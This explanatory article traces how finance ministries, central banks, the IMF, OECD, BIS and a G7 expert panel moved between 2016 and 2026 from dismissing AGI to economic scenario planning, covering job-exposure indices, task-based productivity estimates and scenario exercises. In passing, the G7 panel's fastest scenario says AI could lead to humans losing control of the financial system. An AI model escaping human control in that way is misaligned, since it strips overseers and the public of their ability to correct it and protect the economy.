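# How official opinion on planning for AGI economic scenarios shifted, 2022–2025

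## What planning for AGI means, and what official bodies said before ChatGPT

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence (AI) that can do any intellectual task a human can. In economic policy, planning for AGI means working out in advance how it would affect wages, taxes, growth and banks, and how governments and central banks would respond. Before late 2022, finance ministries and central banks published almost nothing on this. By December 2025, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments and monitors their economies, had held a closed exercise that assumed AI would be able to do a wide range of cognitive and manual work by the early 2030s.

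Official documents define AGI loosely, and not all in the same way. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report from the National Science and Technology Council, defines it as a hypothetical future system that appears to be at least as intelligent as a human in every kind of mental work. Later definitions for central bankers are similar. Because these definitions cover only mental work, a system could meet them and still be unable to mend a boiler. That would leave a good deal of paid work with people, so it matters a lot whether a scenario includes robots. Transformative AI is a looser idea, defined by its effects. It means AI that changes the economy on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, whether or not it meets anyone's definition of AGI. Economists more often describe AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, which spreads through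 most sectors and raises productivity gradually.

Three terms from ordinary economic planning also need to be distinguished: baseline forecast, scenario and contingency plan. In a bank stress test, the supervisor starts from a baseline forecast, the path for the economy that it considers most likely and bases its policy on. It then writes a scenario, say a recession in which unemployment doubles and house prices fall by a third, and has each bank calculate its losses. The supervisor does this to find out which banks would fail in such a recession, not because it expects one. A contingency plan is a set of measures that officials agree on in advance, such as stopping dividends once a bank's capital falls below a certain level. A finance ministry can keep a baseline with modest productivity gains from AI and still study a scenario with AGI in five years. It has a contingency plan only once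 it has decided what measures it would take and what would trigger them.

### Four levels of official commitment

A document with an official logo may commit the institution to a great deal or to nothing at all. From least to most commitment, the levels are:

1. An outside author in an official publication. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, wrote about AGI in the IMF's magazine in December 2023. The IMF chose to print the article and took on no obligation by doing so.
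2. An individual official's speech. Barr (2025), in *AI and Central Banking*, spoke as a governor of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, and added a note that the views were his own.
3. A staff or commissioned report. The finance ministers and central bank governors of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, commissioned one from a panel of outside experts. Videgaray, Aghion and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic and Financial Policymaking*, called their own recommendations non-binding and warned that individual members might not endorse every point.
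4. A policy that the institution itself adopts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and updated them in 2024. The five principles run from inclusive growth to accountability, and none of their headings mentions AGI.

The documents are ranked by commitment, not influence. A governor's speech can move markets the same day, while a staff paper may go unread for years.

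### The record before November 2022

Official bodies did study automation at length. *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016), a report from the Executive Office of the President, cited estimates that automation threatened between 9 and 47 percent of US jobs over the following decade or two. Its signatories included the heads of the Council of Economic Advisers and the National Economic Council, the president's two main sources of economic advice. The report compared those estimates with ordinary turnover, in which shrinking and closing businesses destroy about 6 percent of jobs every three months and slightly more appear elsewhere. It predicted that the damage would fall mostly on lower-paid and less-educated workers, and recommended education, retraining and a stronger safety net.

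International bodies were working on the same question. In 2019 the OECD estimated that automation might replace 14 percent of jobs. In 2020 the IMF and the Institute for New Economic Thinking, a research foundation, held a conference on macroeconomics in the age of AI. Korinek and Stiglitz later thanked its participants for comments on their paper about AI and developing countries.

When AGI comes up in this literature, it is usually set aside. The clearest case is the White House report of October 2016. The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the US government, agreed with what it took to be the consensus among private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. It acknowledged in a footnote that expert guesses ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It concluded that long-term worries about machines far more intelligent than people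 "should have little impact on current policy". The US Treasury and the Council of Economic Advisers were both on the subcommittee that developed the report, so parts of the government responsible for the economy had come across the idea.

Besides pointing to the date, the council argued that the government should adopt almost exactly the same policies in the near to medium term whether or not the fears were justified. Those policies were to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems of existing systems and to pay for research on longer-term problems. This argument is at least coherent when applied to losing control of machines, but it applies poorly to economics, because a treasury that expects wages to remain the main source of household income and tax would not design the same tax system as one that expects wages to collapse.

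The December report came a little closer to planning. Its signatories thought it "unlikely" that machines would match human intelligence broadly within 20 years; the October cover letter had said "very unlikely", and neither document explains the change. The Executive Office of the President also added a recommendation that policymakers consider stronger measures, such as more generous unemployment insurance and job creation, if AI displaced a significant proportion of Americans in the short to medium term. This has the outline of a contingency plan, but nobody defined "significant" or agreed on the measures.

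Britain went further. In the UK government's *National AI Strategy* (2021), published more than a year before ChatGPT, ministers said they took seriously the long-term risk of "non-aligned" AGI, meaning AGI whose goals conflict with human ones. They promised to coordinate assessments of that risk across departments and to monitor AI progress more closely. This was adopted policy, but it was issued by the business and digital departments with the Office for AI, not by the Treasury. The government dealt with long-term AI under governance and safety, separately from any forecast of growth or employment.

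The best evidence that economic institutions had discussed AGI before ChatGPT is an IMF working paper from June 2021. *Technological Progress, Artificial Intelligence, and Inclusive Growth* (Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz 2021) sets out three views of AI's future. The first, which it attributes to the economist Robert Gordon, is that recent innovation matters less than electricity and indoor toilets did. The second is that AI is a general-purpose technology that will restructure the whole economy. The third and most radical, which goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, is that AI will reach human-level general intelligence, start to improve its own design and speed up technological progress.

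Korinek and colleagues considered what that last possibility would mean for wages. If machines can do every task that workers do, at ever lower cost, then an extra hour of human work adds less and less value, and may eventually add too little to cover what a person needs to stay alive. They did not treat this as a forecast, and they noted that such forecasts had a poor record. For about six decades, analysts had kept expecting general AI within 15 to 25 years. They argued for studying the scenario anyway, as in a stress test, because the social damage would be large enough to justify thinking it through beforehand even if the probability is low. The work would also yield lessons for milder outcomes.

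An argument for AGI scenarios appeared under the IMF's name 17 months before ChatGPT. One of its three authors worked there, and the cover carries the usual notice that the views are not those of the IMF, its board or its management. As institutions, finance ministries and central banks were nearly silent on such scenarios, but it would be wrong to say the same of governments in general, and a little unfair to say it of the IMF's researchers.

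### What the counts of AI mentions measure

Central banks did use the term "artificial intelligence". Prattle, a firm that sells automated investment research, counted mentions in the minutes, speeches and policy papers of 16 central banks. According to its figures in *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), mentions rose over a decade to a peak of 1,020 in 2019, then fell sharply in 2020, when the pandemic drew attention away from other subjects. The peak averages about 64 mentions per bank across everything each one published that year. The Fed, Norway's Norges Bank and the European Central Bank had the most total mentions over five years. But Evan Schnidman of Prattle, in his contribution to *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), wrote that the Bank of England mentioned AI most frequently. The rankings may differ because he was comparing rates rather than totals.

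Much of the official interest in AI was in its use as a tool, which did not require a view on whether machines would one day do most human work. Central banks wanted AI for forecasting, risk management and supervision, and they watched how lenders used it. Barr traces the Fed's interest back to 1997, when Governor Susan Phillips mentioned the use of AI in consumer loan decisions.

Research at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, suggests that AI had only a small place as a separate subject in central bankers' speeches. For *Mapping the Space of Central Bankers' Ideas*, Park, Perez-Cruz and Shin (2025) collected 19,742 speeches from January 1997 to March 2025. They used a language model to summarise each speech, converted the summaries into numerical vectors and used an algorithm to group similar ones, concentrating on 40 major central banks. Climate change,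 Islamic finance and money laundering each have their own topic among the 49 that the algorithm produced, but AI does not.

Park and colleagues show that AI had not become a large, distinct theme by early 2025, but their method could miss speeches that discussed it. A topic had to contain at least 50 speeches, and many of the groups formed around a country or region, so if a governor spent ten minutes on AI in a speech about the Japanese economy, the speech would probably be grouped under Japan. Barr also counted at least seven speeches by Fed governors with "AI" in the title in the year to November 2025.

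A central bank can discuss AI more often and still have no scenario for AGI. In *AI Investment Mania Has Begun to Percolate through the Economy*, Richter (2026) counted 21 uses of "AI" in the minutes of the Fed's June 2026 meeting, up from 8 in April. Most were about the construction boom, business investment and the pressure both put on prices.

### ChatGPT and the first interest in 2023

To explain what changed, the G7 panel (Videgaray and colleagues) divides the history of AI into a long period of very little progress, about 15 years of faster progress and then five years of unexpectedly rapid progress. In June 2020, the company OpenAI released GPT-3, a large language model (a program that learns to predict the next word from vast amounts of text). It was far more capable than the previous version and startled AI researchers, but economic officials mostly carried on as before. The panel's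 "tipping point" was ChatGPT in 2022, which built on GPT-3 and became the first general-purpose AI tool with a global audience.

If that is right, officials reacted to a product they could try, more than two years after the research result behind it. The kind of work ChatGPT could do probably mattered too. In 2016 the White House's economists had worried mainly about low-paid jobs, but ChatGPT wrote prose and computer code, which is closer to the work of central bank staff.

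The panel also gave a reason for planning that the White House had not had in 2016. Developers had found that language models improve fairly predictably as they add computing power, data and model size, a pattern known as scaling laws. These laws are mostly empirical, with only a partial theory to explain them, and experts disagree about how long they will last. If they hold, Videgaray and colleagues argued, AI systems able to plan and reason could arrive soon, followed eventually by AGI, and policy would have to change quickly. If returns diminish, the disruption will be slower and smaller. The panel therefore told ministers to prepare for several scenarios, two of them with AGI, because the right policy now depended on which one occurred, whereas the council had argued in 2016 that it would be almost the same in every case.

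This account is retrospective, and the panel included Korinek, who had made the case for such scenarios before ChatGPT existed. Barr also dates a new era from ChatGPT's launch. Neither source attributes a particular ministry's change of mind to the launch, so the timing is better established than the cause. The panel also did not expect machines to take over all work soon, and it judged general-purpose household robots "not imminent".

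Political leaders acted first, and they focused on safety. The G7 launched its Hiroshima process on rules for advanced AI in May 2023, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety that November. The early signs among economic institutions were smaller. In September 2023 Korinek gave a presentation to the Polish and Hungarian central banks titled *Transformative Advances in AI and Implications for Economic Policy*. It included a slide headed "Preparing for AGI", and he told his audience to prepare for a range of scenarios.

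His reasoning started from the Industrial Revolution. As machines took over some tasks, workers moved to ones that machines could not yet do, and wages rose. Whether that can continue depends on whether human abilities have a limit. If they do, machines may eventually do every task, leaving workers none to move to. Korinek showed the central bankers three cases. In the first, output and wages grow as usual. In the second, AGI arrives within 20 years, and output takes off while the marginal product of labour (the value that an extra hour of work adds, which in standard theory sets the wage) plummets. In the third, AGI arrives within five years, and growth takes off even faster.

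He tied this to the central banks' own responsibilities. Higher productivity would affect inflation and the level of interest rates that keeps the economy in balance, and upheaval in the labour market could cause losses for banks. He cited the tractor, which disrupted farming in the 1920s, as a precedent, and did not want a repeat of 1929. This ranks very low as official commitment, because the two central banks had only listened to a professor.

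Serving officials were more cautious. On 22 September 2023 the Fed governor Lisa Cook spoke at an academic conference in Toronto about generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images), productivity and the labour market. When she cited that speech in July 2025, she still described AI as the next general-purpose technology, like the printing press and electric power.

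## Official estimates of effects on jobs and productivity, 2023–2024

Cook's comparison with electricity was also the working assumption behind most official estimates published over the following year. Economists at the IMF, the OECD and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) estimated how many jobs AI systems roughly like those of the time could affect, and how much they could add to output. They published these estimates in 2024, and the OECD has since raised its own.

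### How the IMF counted exposed jobs

*Gen-AI*, a staff note from January 2024 (Cazzaniga, Jaumotte and colleagues), estimates that almost 40 percent of jobs worldwide, and about 60 percent in advanced economies, are exposed to AI. A job is exposed if AI could do much of the work, whether by helping the worker or by replacing them, so the figures are not a forecast of job losses.

The scoring starts from an index built by Felten, Raj and Seamans. They measured how closely 10 applications of AI matched 52 human abilities, then weighted each ability by its importance and complexity in a given occupation. Judges and office clerks both score high on this index because AI has become good at analysing text.

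To tell such jobs apart, the IMF's economists added a score for complementarity, meaning AI's potential to support a worker without taking over. They used descriptions of working conditions and skills from O*NET, a database of occupations, and judged case by case where society would insist on keeping a person in charge. Jobs score high when decisions are critical and mistakes have grave consequences. Judges and clerks are both exposed to AI, but judges are therefore fairly well protected and clerks much less so.

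Cazzaniga and colleagues then split the occupations at the median of each score and applied these categories to employment data from 142 countries. In the average advanced economy, 27 percent of workers, including surgeons and lawyers, are in jobs with high exposure and high complementarity. Another 33 percent, including telemarketers, are in jobs with high exposure and low complementarity. The remaining 40 percent, including dishwashers, are in jobs with low exposure. The share of workers in high-exposure jobs is 40 percent in emerging economies and 26 percent in low-income countries, where more people farm or do other manual work.

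Because the dividing line is the median, about half of the occupations count as highly exposed however capable AI is. If AI became twice as capable at everything, neither the ranking nor the 60 percent figure would change. The economists acknowledged that both scores are only relative. They also left out AI combined with robotics and assumed that the tasks within each occupation stay fixed, so they considered the results more relevant to the short and medium term.

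The G7 panel, Videgaray and colleagues, cited the IMF note for the claim that nearly 40 percent of the world's jobs "are at risk due to AI-driven automation", but the note measured exposure to AI and does not support that claim. The panel also cited a study from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, which found that AI could replace 5.1 percent of jobs and improve 13.4 percent. Much of the gap between 5 and 40 percent exists because the lower figure counts only jobs that AI could replace.

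Cazzaniga and colleagues used a model of the British economy to estimate how exposure to AI would affect incomes. They assumed that firms adopt AI to its full potential and that the labour share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls by 5.5 percentage points, as it did in Britain between 1980 and 2014. With strong complementarity but no wider productivity boost, output rises by about 10 percent, but low-income workers lose 2 percent of their income while those at the top gain almost 8 percent. Everyone gains only if workers' productivity growth also rises by close to 1.5 percentage points a year for a decade. In that case, output rises by 16 percent and incomes rise by between 2 and almost 14 percent. Every version bases the size of the shock to workers on the last wave of automation, so the model did not test the effects of a larger shock.

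### The task-based formula for productivity

Estimates of productivity also treat a job as a bundle of tasks. The best-known calculation is by the economist Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, which circulated as a working paper in 2024. It rests on a result called Hulten's theorem:

gain in total factor productivity ≈ share of tasks affected × average cost saving on those tasks

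Total factor productivity is the part of output growth that more labour and more capital do not explain. The "share of tasks" means their share of economic value, not their share of the number of tasks. Suppose that writing letters makes up 5 percent of an insurer's costs and AI makes it 20 percent cheaper. The insurer's total costs fall by 1 percent, so it can do about 1 percent more with the same resources. Acemoglu did the same calculation for a whole economy.

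Acemoglu started from an estimate that about 20 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, and assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with AI tools suggested a saving of about 27 percent on labour, which is a little over half of the cost of these tasks, so the average cost saving is 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of about 0.66 percent over the decade, or less than 0.07 percentage points a year. He thought that even this might be too high, because the experiments had tested tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

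If AI can profitably do half of all tasks, with the same saving on each, the formula gives 0.5 × 0.144 = 7.2 percent over ten years, almost eleven times as much. The whole increase comes from the assumed share of tasks, which is the number experts on AI disagree about most.

The formula is an approximation that works best for small changes. It is slightly off in the example with half of all tasks, where the true gain is 7.8 percent if production still needs the same mix of tasks. If AI instead cut the cost of those tasks by 90 percent, the formula would give a gain of 45 percent, but something that used to cost £100 would now cost £55, so the same money would buy 82 percent more. The gain would be larger still if firms could also switch towards the tasks that had become cheap.

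### The range that officials reported

The G7 panel, which included Philippe Aghion, compared Acemoglu's result with that of Aghion and Bunel (2024). Aghion and Bunel used much the same formula, but assumed that 60 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, that half of those will be profitable to automate as computing gets cheaper, and that the gain on each will be 40 percent. Multiplying these figures gives 12 percent over ten years. Their median estimate is lower, at 0.68 percentage points a year, which is about the result of applying the 40 percent only to labour costs.

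The 60 percent figure comes from earlier IMF research on exposure and complementarity. It was designed to rank occupations but became the main input to a growth forecast. Videgaray and colleagues describe it as a share of jobs in one place and a share of tasks in another. The two differ because someone in an exposed occupation may spend much of the day on work that AI cannot do.

Aghion and Bunel estimated that AI would raise annual productivity growth by 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points, depending on which studies they drew on. Rounded, this is the panel's headline range of 0.1 to 1.2. After ten years, productivity would be about 1 percent higher than without AI at the low end of the range, and about 13 percent higher at the high end.

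Aghion and Bunel also estimated AI's effect by comparing it with earlier technologies instead of counting tasks. If AI raises productivity growth as much as digital technology did in the United States around 2000, the gain is about 0.8 percentage points a year, and if it matches electricity in the 1920s, about 1.3. But this assumes that AI is in the same class as those technologies, which is part of what needs to be forecast.

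In April 2024, the OECD's *Artificial intelligence promises and perils for productivity and broad based economic growth* (2024) contrasted optimists, who expected AI to add 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth, with Acemoglu, whose lower figure it tied to AI's "current capabilities". That November, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Miracle or Myth*, published an estimate for the United States that was well above Acemoglu's and below the optimists'. They combined measured gains on individual tasks with each sector's exposure to AI and the likely speed of adoption, then added up the effects using a model of how sectors buy from one another.

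*Artificial intelligence and the economy* (2024), the AI chapter of the BIS's annual report, called the effect on productivity potentially "sizeable" but made no estimate of its own. It listed other estimates in a footnote, with Acemoglu's as the low exception.

| Estimate, 2024 | What it measures | Percentage points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | Total factor productivity | Under 0.07 |
| *Miracle or Myth* | Total factor productivity | 0.25 to 0.6 |
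| *Miracle or Myth* | Labour productivity (output per worker or hour) | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| BIS, citing other research | Labour productivity | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| Videgaray and colleagues, citing other research | Productivity | 0.1 to 1.2 |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Labour productivity also rises when firms give each worker more equipment, so it usually grows faster than total factor productivity.

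### The BIS on AGI and inflation

The BIS chapter carries more institutional weight than the IMF's staff notes because the bank published it as its own. The accompanying press release, *Central banks must prepare for AI's profound impact on economy* (2024), urged policymakers to anticipate AI's "transformative effects" but did not extend this to AGI. In the chapter, the BIS mentioned an "active debate" about whether better pattern recognition could lead to AGI but did not pursue the question, reasoning that the existing tools mattered either way.

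BIS researchers found that language models solved a well-known logic puzzle perfectly in its original wording but failed when someone changed details such as names and dates. They concluded that AI was "not yet able to perform tasks that require logical reasoning and judgment". Later models have made that judgement out of date.

For central banks, the more practical question was inflation. AI lets firms produce more, which pushes prices down, but households that expect to be richer may start spending before the extra output arrives. In the BIS analysis, AI lowers inflation at first if people do not foresee the gains, and raises it if they do. An initial fall is more likely, according to the analysis, because earlier general-purpose technologies had that effect. In either case, higher demand could push inflation up later. The analysis is useful for setting interest rates, but it assumes that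 most people still have wages to spend.

### The IMF's fiscal note of June 2024

That same month, the IMF's fiscal economists went further in *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (Brollo, Dabla-Norris and colleagues, 2024), advising governments to prepare for "both business as usual and highly disruptive scenarios". They considered the possibility that machines would become able to do all cognitive work within a relatively short period, which they said would be the most severe disruption for workers. Governments would then have to redesign unemployment insurance. If work itself changed dramatically, they might also need unconditional transfers, which do not depend on having or seeking a job, and should think about how to deliver them.

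The paper's main simulation is much milder. Machines become more productive in one of two sectors, and employment there falls by 20 percent over about 15 years. Unemployment rises for a while as people look for work in the other sector, but it ends up lower than at the start, wages end up about 15 percent higher, and nobody in the model needs an unconditional transfer.

Brollo and colleagues compared two ways of making unemployment benefits more generous. One permanently raises the share of lost wages that benefits replace by 1 percentage point. The other raises that share only when unemployment is more than 1 percentage point above its normal level, and raises it further as unemployment climbs. The temporary increase performed better because it supports people during the transition without discouraging them from looking for work afterwards. Because its trigger and the measure itself are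 fixed in advance, it is much closer to a contingency plan than anything the White House proposed in 2016. But it was a staff proposal, and no government had adopted it.

They were more cautious about taxing AI, and advised against a special tax because officials would struggle to define which machines replace workers and companies could move their AI abroad. In the model, a temporary tax on automation improves welfare if moving between jobs is very costly, but probably reduces it if the costs are modest. They preferred stronger taxes on capital income in general. Advanced economies taxed labour and capital at similar average rates in the early 1980s, but by 2018 the rate on capital was almost 10 percentage points lower than the rate on labour. That gap matters more if AI shifts income from wages to profits, and governments can close it without knowing when AGI will arrive.

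### Gradual diffusion and the missing case of AGI

Estimates like these were a reasonable place to start because their inputs can at least be checked, and some come from people doing real work. A forecast of AGI in five years had no comparable evidence behind it. The BIS noted that an AI assistant had raised the productivity of customer support staff by 14 percent, and that ChatGPT had cut the time professionals needed for writing tasks by 40 percent.

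History also suggested that diffusion, the spread of a technology into ordinary use, would take time. Videgaray and colleagues gave the example of electricity. Factories with electric power kept their machines arranged around a central drive shaft, as in the days of steam and water mills. Productivity surged only after they had fully adopted electric motors and the assembly line, decades after electricity first became available. Firms using AI may likewise have to reorganise before they see much benefit.

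The panel and the BIS both thought that AI could spread faster than that. ChatGPT had reached a million users in less than a week, and nearly half of US households had used generative AI in the previous year. But these figures are better evidence of curiosity than of output, because trying a chatbot at home is a much smaller change than reorganizing a company's accounts department around one.

To estimate the effects of AI that can do much more than the systems in the experiments, an economist can put a larger share of tasks into the formula, but the estimate then rests on an assumption about future AI rather than on observed evidence. With AGI, the formula stops working. If machines did every task for almost nothing, production costs would nearly disappear, yet the formula could give a gain of at most 100 percent. It also cannot show how much of the gain would reach workers, which a treasury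 that relies on taxing wages would need to know.

These estimates also leave out faster research. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Acemoglu claimed to cover AI's whole economic effect but left out the most important channels. It argued that helping scientists make more use of computing power could alone double productivity growth. Videgaray and colleagues similarly noted that Aghion and Bunel's estimate of 0.68 could be too low because AI might automate the search for new ideas, though it could also be too high if a few companies control the market. They left AGI out of their own productivity range and covered it in separate scenarios.

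By the end of 2025 the OECD's economists had raised their estimates, mostly at the upper end of the range. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues (2025) extended the work to the G7 and projected that AI would add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth in the most exposed countries, depending on how quickly firms adopt it. A later version of *Miracle or Myth* put the gain in total factor productivity at 0.3 to 0.9 points, according to the abstract reproduced by the blogger himaginary (2025) in *奇跡か伝説か*. The economists still used Acemoglu's task-based framework, and even their highest estimate was below the 1.5 points that some optimists had expected in 2024.

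## Scenario exercises and speeches that included AGI, 2023–2025

The task-based formula does not work for AGI, so economists studying AGI instead described possible futures and worked out how each would affect wages, taxes and banks. These scenarios appeared first in a magazine article, then in an expert report for the G7 and several speeches by a Fed governor, and, within two years, in a closed exercise at the IMF.

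### Korinek's article in the IMF's magazine, December 2023

In *Scenario Planning for an A(G)I Future*, Korinek (2023) presented to a much wider audience the three scenarios he had shown the Polish and Hungarian central banks that September: business as usual, AGI within 20 years and AGI within five years. He called AGI within 20 years the "baseline", but the label was his own and the IMF did not base its forecasts on it. He wrote that he was highly uncertain and gave each scenario a probability of more than 10 percent. That implies a chance of more than 20 percent that AGI arrives within 20 years, but the probability of business as usual could be anywhere between 10 and 80 percent.

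Korinek took AGI seriously mainly because of Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who helped to found deep learning, the method behind modern AI. In May 2023 Hinton said he had suddenly changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and guessed that AGI might be 5 to 20 years away. Korinek added that the computing power used to train the leading systems had doubled every six months for a decade. Other researchers were sceptical. Because experts disagreed so widely, Korinek argued that governments should act like investors who spread their money over several assets, and test how their tax systems, safety nets and financial rules would perform in each scenario.

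A government cannot run a mix of two tax systems the way an investor holds a mix of assets, but it can choose measures that are easy to expand. Korinek's example was a small basic income. With the payment system already in place, the government could increase the payments if wages collapsed.

Korinek illustrated the scenarios with a model he had built with the economist Donghyun Suh. As in his presentation, output takes off in the two AGI scenarios and wages collapse, after rising at first while labour is still scarce. Since output grows for the same reason that wages fall, namely that machines replace workers, the economy could afford to compensate people for their lost wages. The model assumes efficient markets, and Korinek warned that regulation or a shortage of chips could delay these changes. Society might also choose to keep human priests, judges and lawmakers.

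In his AGI scenarios machines can do all human work, which would take capable robots as well as AGI.

### The G7 panel's three scenarios, December 2024

A year later the G7's finance ministers and central bank governors received a version of the same scenarios in the report they had commissioned. Videgaray and colleagues, including Korinek, changed the names and shortened the fastest timeline:

- **Conventional Wisdom:** AI spreads gradually, and productivity grows about as it did during the computer and internet boom.
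- **Intermediate AGI:** AI approaches human-level performance over about 20 years, with serious economic challenges by the 2040s.
- **Accelerated AGI:** AGI arrives in 3 to 5 years, between 2027 and 2029.

The panel took these dates from other people's predictions. The 20-year figure is the upper end of Hinton's range, and the fastest scenario combines the lower end with forecasts from Silicon Valley, such as one by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Hinton had offered his range "without much confidence", and the panel did not assign probabilities to any of the scenarios.

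The panel instead made the same argument as Korinek, Schindler and Stiglitz had in 2021, that extreme consequences justify planning for an unlikely scenario. Households buy fire insurance for the same reason, but they can compare its price with the risk. The panel's argument is a good reason to spend some staff time on AGI, but whether a finance minister should change the tax system now depends on how likely AGI is and how harmful it would be to wait.

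Much of the analysis concerned finance. Under Conventional Wisdom, regulators mostly face the technical problems of fitting AI into banks and markets. Under Intermediate AGI, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) may design and sell complex financial products, and regulators struggle to keep up. Accelerated AGI could lead to humans losing control of the financial system, while mass job losses cause people to default on their loans. The panel noted that many experts thought robots lagged behind AI, "but perhaps not by much", and that AGI would probably help to design better ones.

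The ten recommendations were less dramatic. Videgaray and colleagues told governments to hire AI experts, modernise their data systems and improve cybersecurity, which would make sense even if AGI never arrived. They also suggested that finance ministries and central banks review their AI policies every year. Only their recommendation on jobs dealt directly with AI that matches people at most tasks. They wrote that governments might then have to fundamentally rethink the safety net.

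The panel left the harder choices to governments, which were to fill in a "policy preparedness matrix". Its rows list policy tools, from research funding and competition policy to redistribution and financial regulation, and its columns are the three scenarios. Each government was to write in the policy it would use in each scenario and how ready it was to use it. For redistribution, for example, a government might put retraining under Conventional Wisdom and cash payments to every adult under Accelerated AGI. A policy that suited all three scenarios could start at once.

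The panel published the matrix with empty cells because countries differ in their laws, priorities and attitudes to risk. That was reasonable for a group with no authority over any budget, but it left the G7 with a format for a plan and without an actual plan. The matrix also has no place to specify what event would trigger each policy, so even a completed one would not be a contingency plan.

### Barr's speeches at the Federal Reserve

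Barr first set out AI scenarios in New York on 18 February 2025, when he was the Fed's vice chair for supervision. He was giving his own views, as in his later speeches. In *Artificial Intelligence* (Barr, 2025), he contrasted incremental progress, in which generative AI mostly helps people do their existing work, with transformative change, in which AI directs scientific research and speeds up work on incurable diseases, fusion energy and robotic factories.

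He did not use the term AGI in the body of the speech, but he described AI agents and cited speculation about a "country of geniuses in a data center", a phrase from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Unlike Korinek and the panel, he gave no dates. He wanted scenarios to widen the range of outcomes people considered, and he expected elements of both to occur. He also warned that in the milder scenario, markets could fall as they did after the dot-com boom if investors had paid for breakthroughs and got modest improvements.

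Barr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, applied the two scenarios to jobs at a conference in Reykjavík that May. He said economists have long doubted that machines cause mass unemployment, because there is no fixed amount of work to be done, but that AI's abilities were broad enough to ask whether this time would be different. For the transformative case, he quoted Korinek's description of AI moving towards "mastering all forms of cognitive work", which describes AGI without using the term. Even in that case, he expected some workers to keep their jobs for a time: plumbers, because the work is hard to automate; carers, because people want a human; and judges, because the law would require one.

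Barr then discussed two quantities that the Fed relies on but cannot observe. One is the natural rate of unemployment, the lowest rate the economy can sustain without pushing up inflation. If AI made skills obsolete faster than people could retrain, this rate might rise, and a central bank that mistook the change for a recession could cut interest rates when it should not. The other is the neutral interest rate, which keeps the economy in balance and tends to rise with faster productivity growth. He left decisions about how to share the gains mostly to other policymakers.

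In November 2025 Barr repeated the two scenarios and said it was difficult to predict which of them, or what mix of the two, would occur. He said that AI companies' plans for $3 trillion of data centres showed their confidence, but that demand might not keep up.

His language was much starker in February 2026. *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026) described a "jobless boom" in which AI improves exponentially, layoffs soar and a large share of the population becomes "essentially unemployable". Barr added a scenario in which AI stalls because developers run out of training data, electricity or capital. The main danger is then to finance rather than jobs, because borrowers have built data centres that nobody needs. Railway failures had weakened American banks in the same way before the panic of 1893. Neither Korinek nor the G7 panel had included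 a bust in their scenarios.

Barr thought the evidence so far fitted gradual adoption. AI had not substantially affected total employment, although young workers in some exposed occupations were doing worse. His base case was that disruption to jobs would be painful but relatively short. Axios' *Fed governor Barr* (2026) introduced the speech by describing economic policymakers as "bracing for a range of potential AI outcomes", but one governor's speech is weak evidence about policymakers in general.

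### The IMF workshop of December 2025

The IMF's exercise made the strongest assumptions about technology. Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) published the results that April in a staff note, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, with the usual statement that the views were not necessarily those of the IMF. Korinek's research initiative at the University of Virginia co-organised the workshop, and the Windfall Trust, an outside organisation, helped write the scenarios.

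After a day of presentations, about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts met privately on 11 December. Their institutions included the Fed's board, the AI company Google DeepMind and several universities. They split into six groups, each with one scenario and a set of topics. In the first session they worked out what would happen over five years if governments did nothing new, and in the second how governments would or should respond.

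Both scenarios assumed that AI would reach the level of human experts within five years, and that by the early 2030s AI and robots would be technically able to do most cognitive and physical work. The organisers took this timeline from the heads of leading AI companies and acknowledged that it was much faster than the median economic forecast. They fixed the timeline so that participants would not spend the day arguing about whether such AI was possible. The scenarios differed in how quickly people and firms adopted AI.

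| | Baseline diffusion | Runaway diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Many countries restrict AI and protect jobs | Governments do little to slow it |
| Services | Licensing rules and the cost of human supervision limit its use | AI works in finance, health care and education with little supervision |
| Robots | Safety rules slow them down in factories and mines | They spread quickly and build more robots |
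| Firms | Many struggle at first to use the technology | Some have few employees or none |

"Baseline" is a confusing name, because even the slow scenario assumes far more capable AI than an ordinary economic forecast does. It also includes a financial shock in 2027, when disappointing returns make investors doubt the AI companies' projections and firms that have borrowed to build data centres get into trouble.

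Participants expected output to rise in both scenarios, and to rise more with runaway diffusion. They also expected widespread job losses, with rich countries and owners of capital taking most of the gains. In the slow scenario, licensing rules and unions protect older workers, so young people bear more of the job losses.

The central problem for government finances was that income tax receipts fall when fewer people earn wages. Higher corporate taxes would only partly replace the loss, because companies can move their profits abroad, and countries that buy AI services from elsewhere would suffer most. Barhoumi and colleagues advised against "robot taxes" and favoured taxing individuals' capital income more effectively in either scenario, much as the IMF's fiscal economists had in 2024. Benefits would have to depend less on having had a job. In extreme cases, governments might come under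 pressure to consider a universal basic income when they had less money to pay for one.

Unemployment would become a poorer guide to inflation for central banks. They normally treat high unemployment as a sign of spare capacity in the economy, but if machines do most of the work, unemployment would be a poor measure of how much more firms could produce. Prices could rise or fall, because automation increases supply and lost wages reduce demand, while investment raises demand. Participants also thought interest rate changes might have weaker effects, which made it more useful to test policy against several scenarios.

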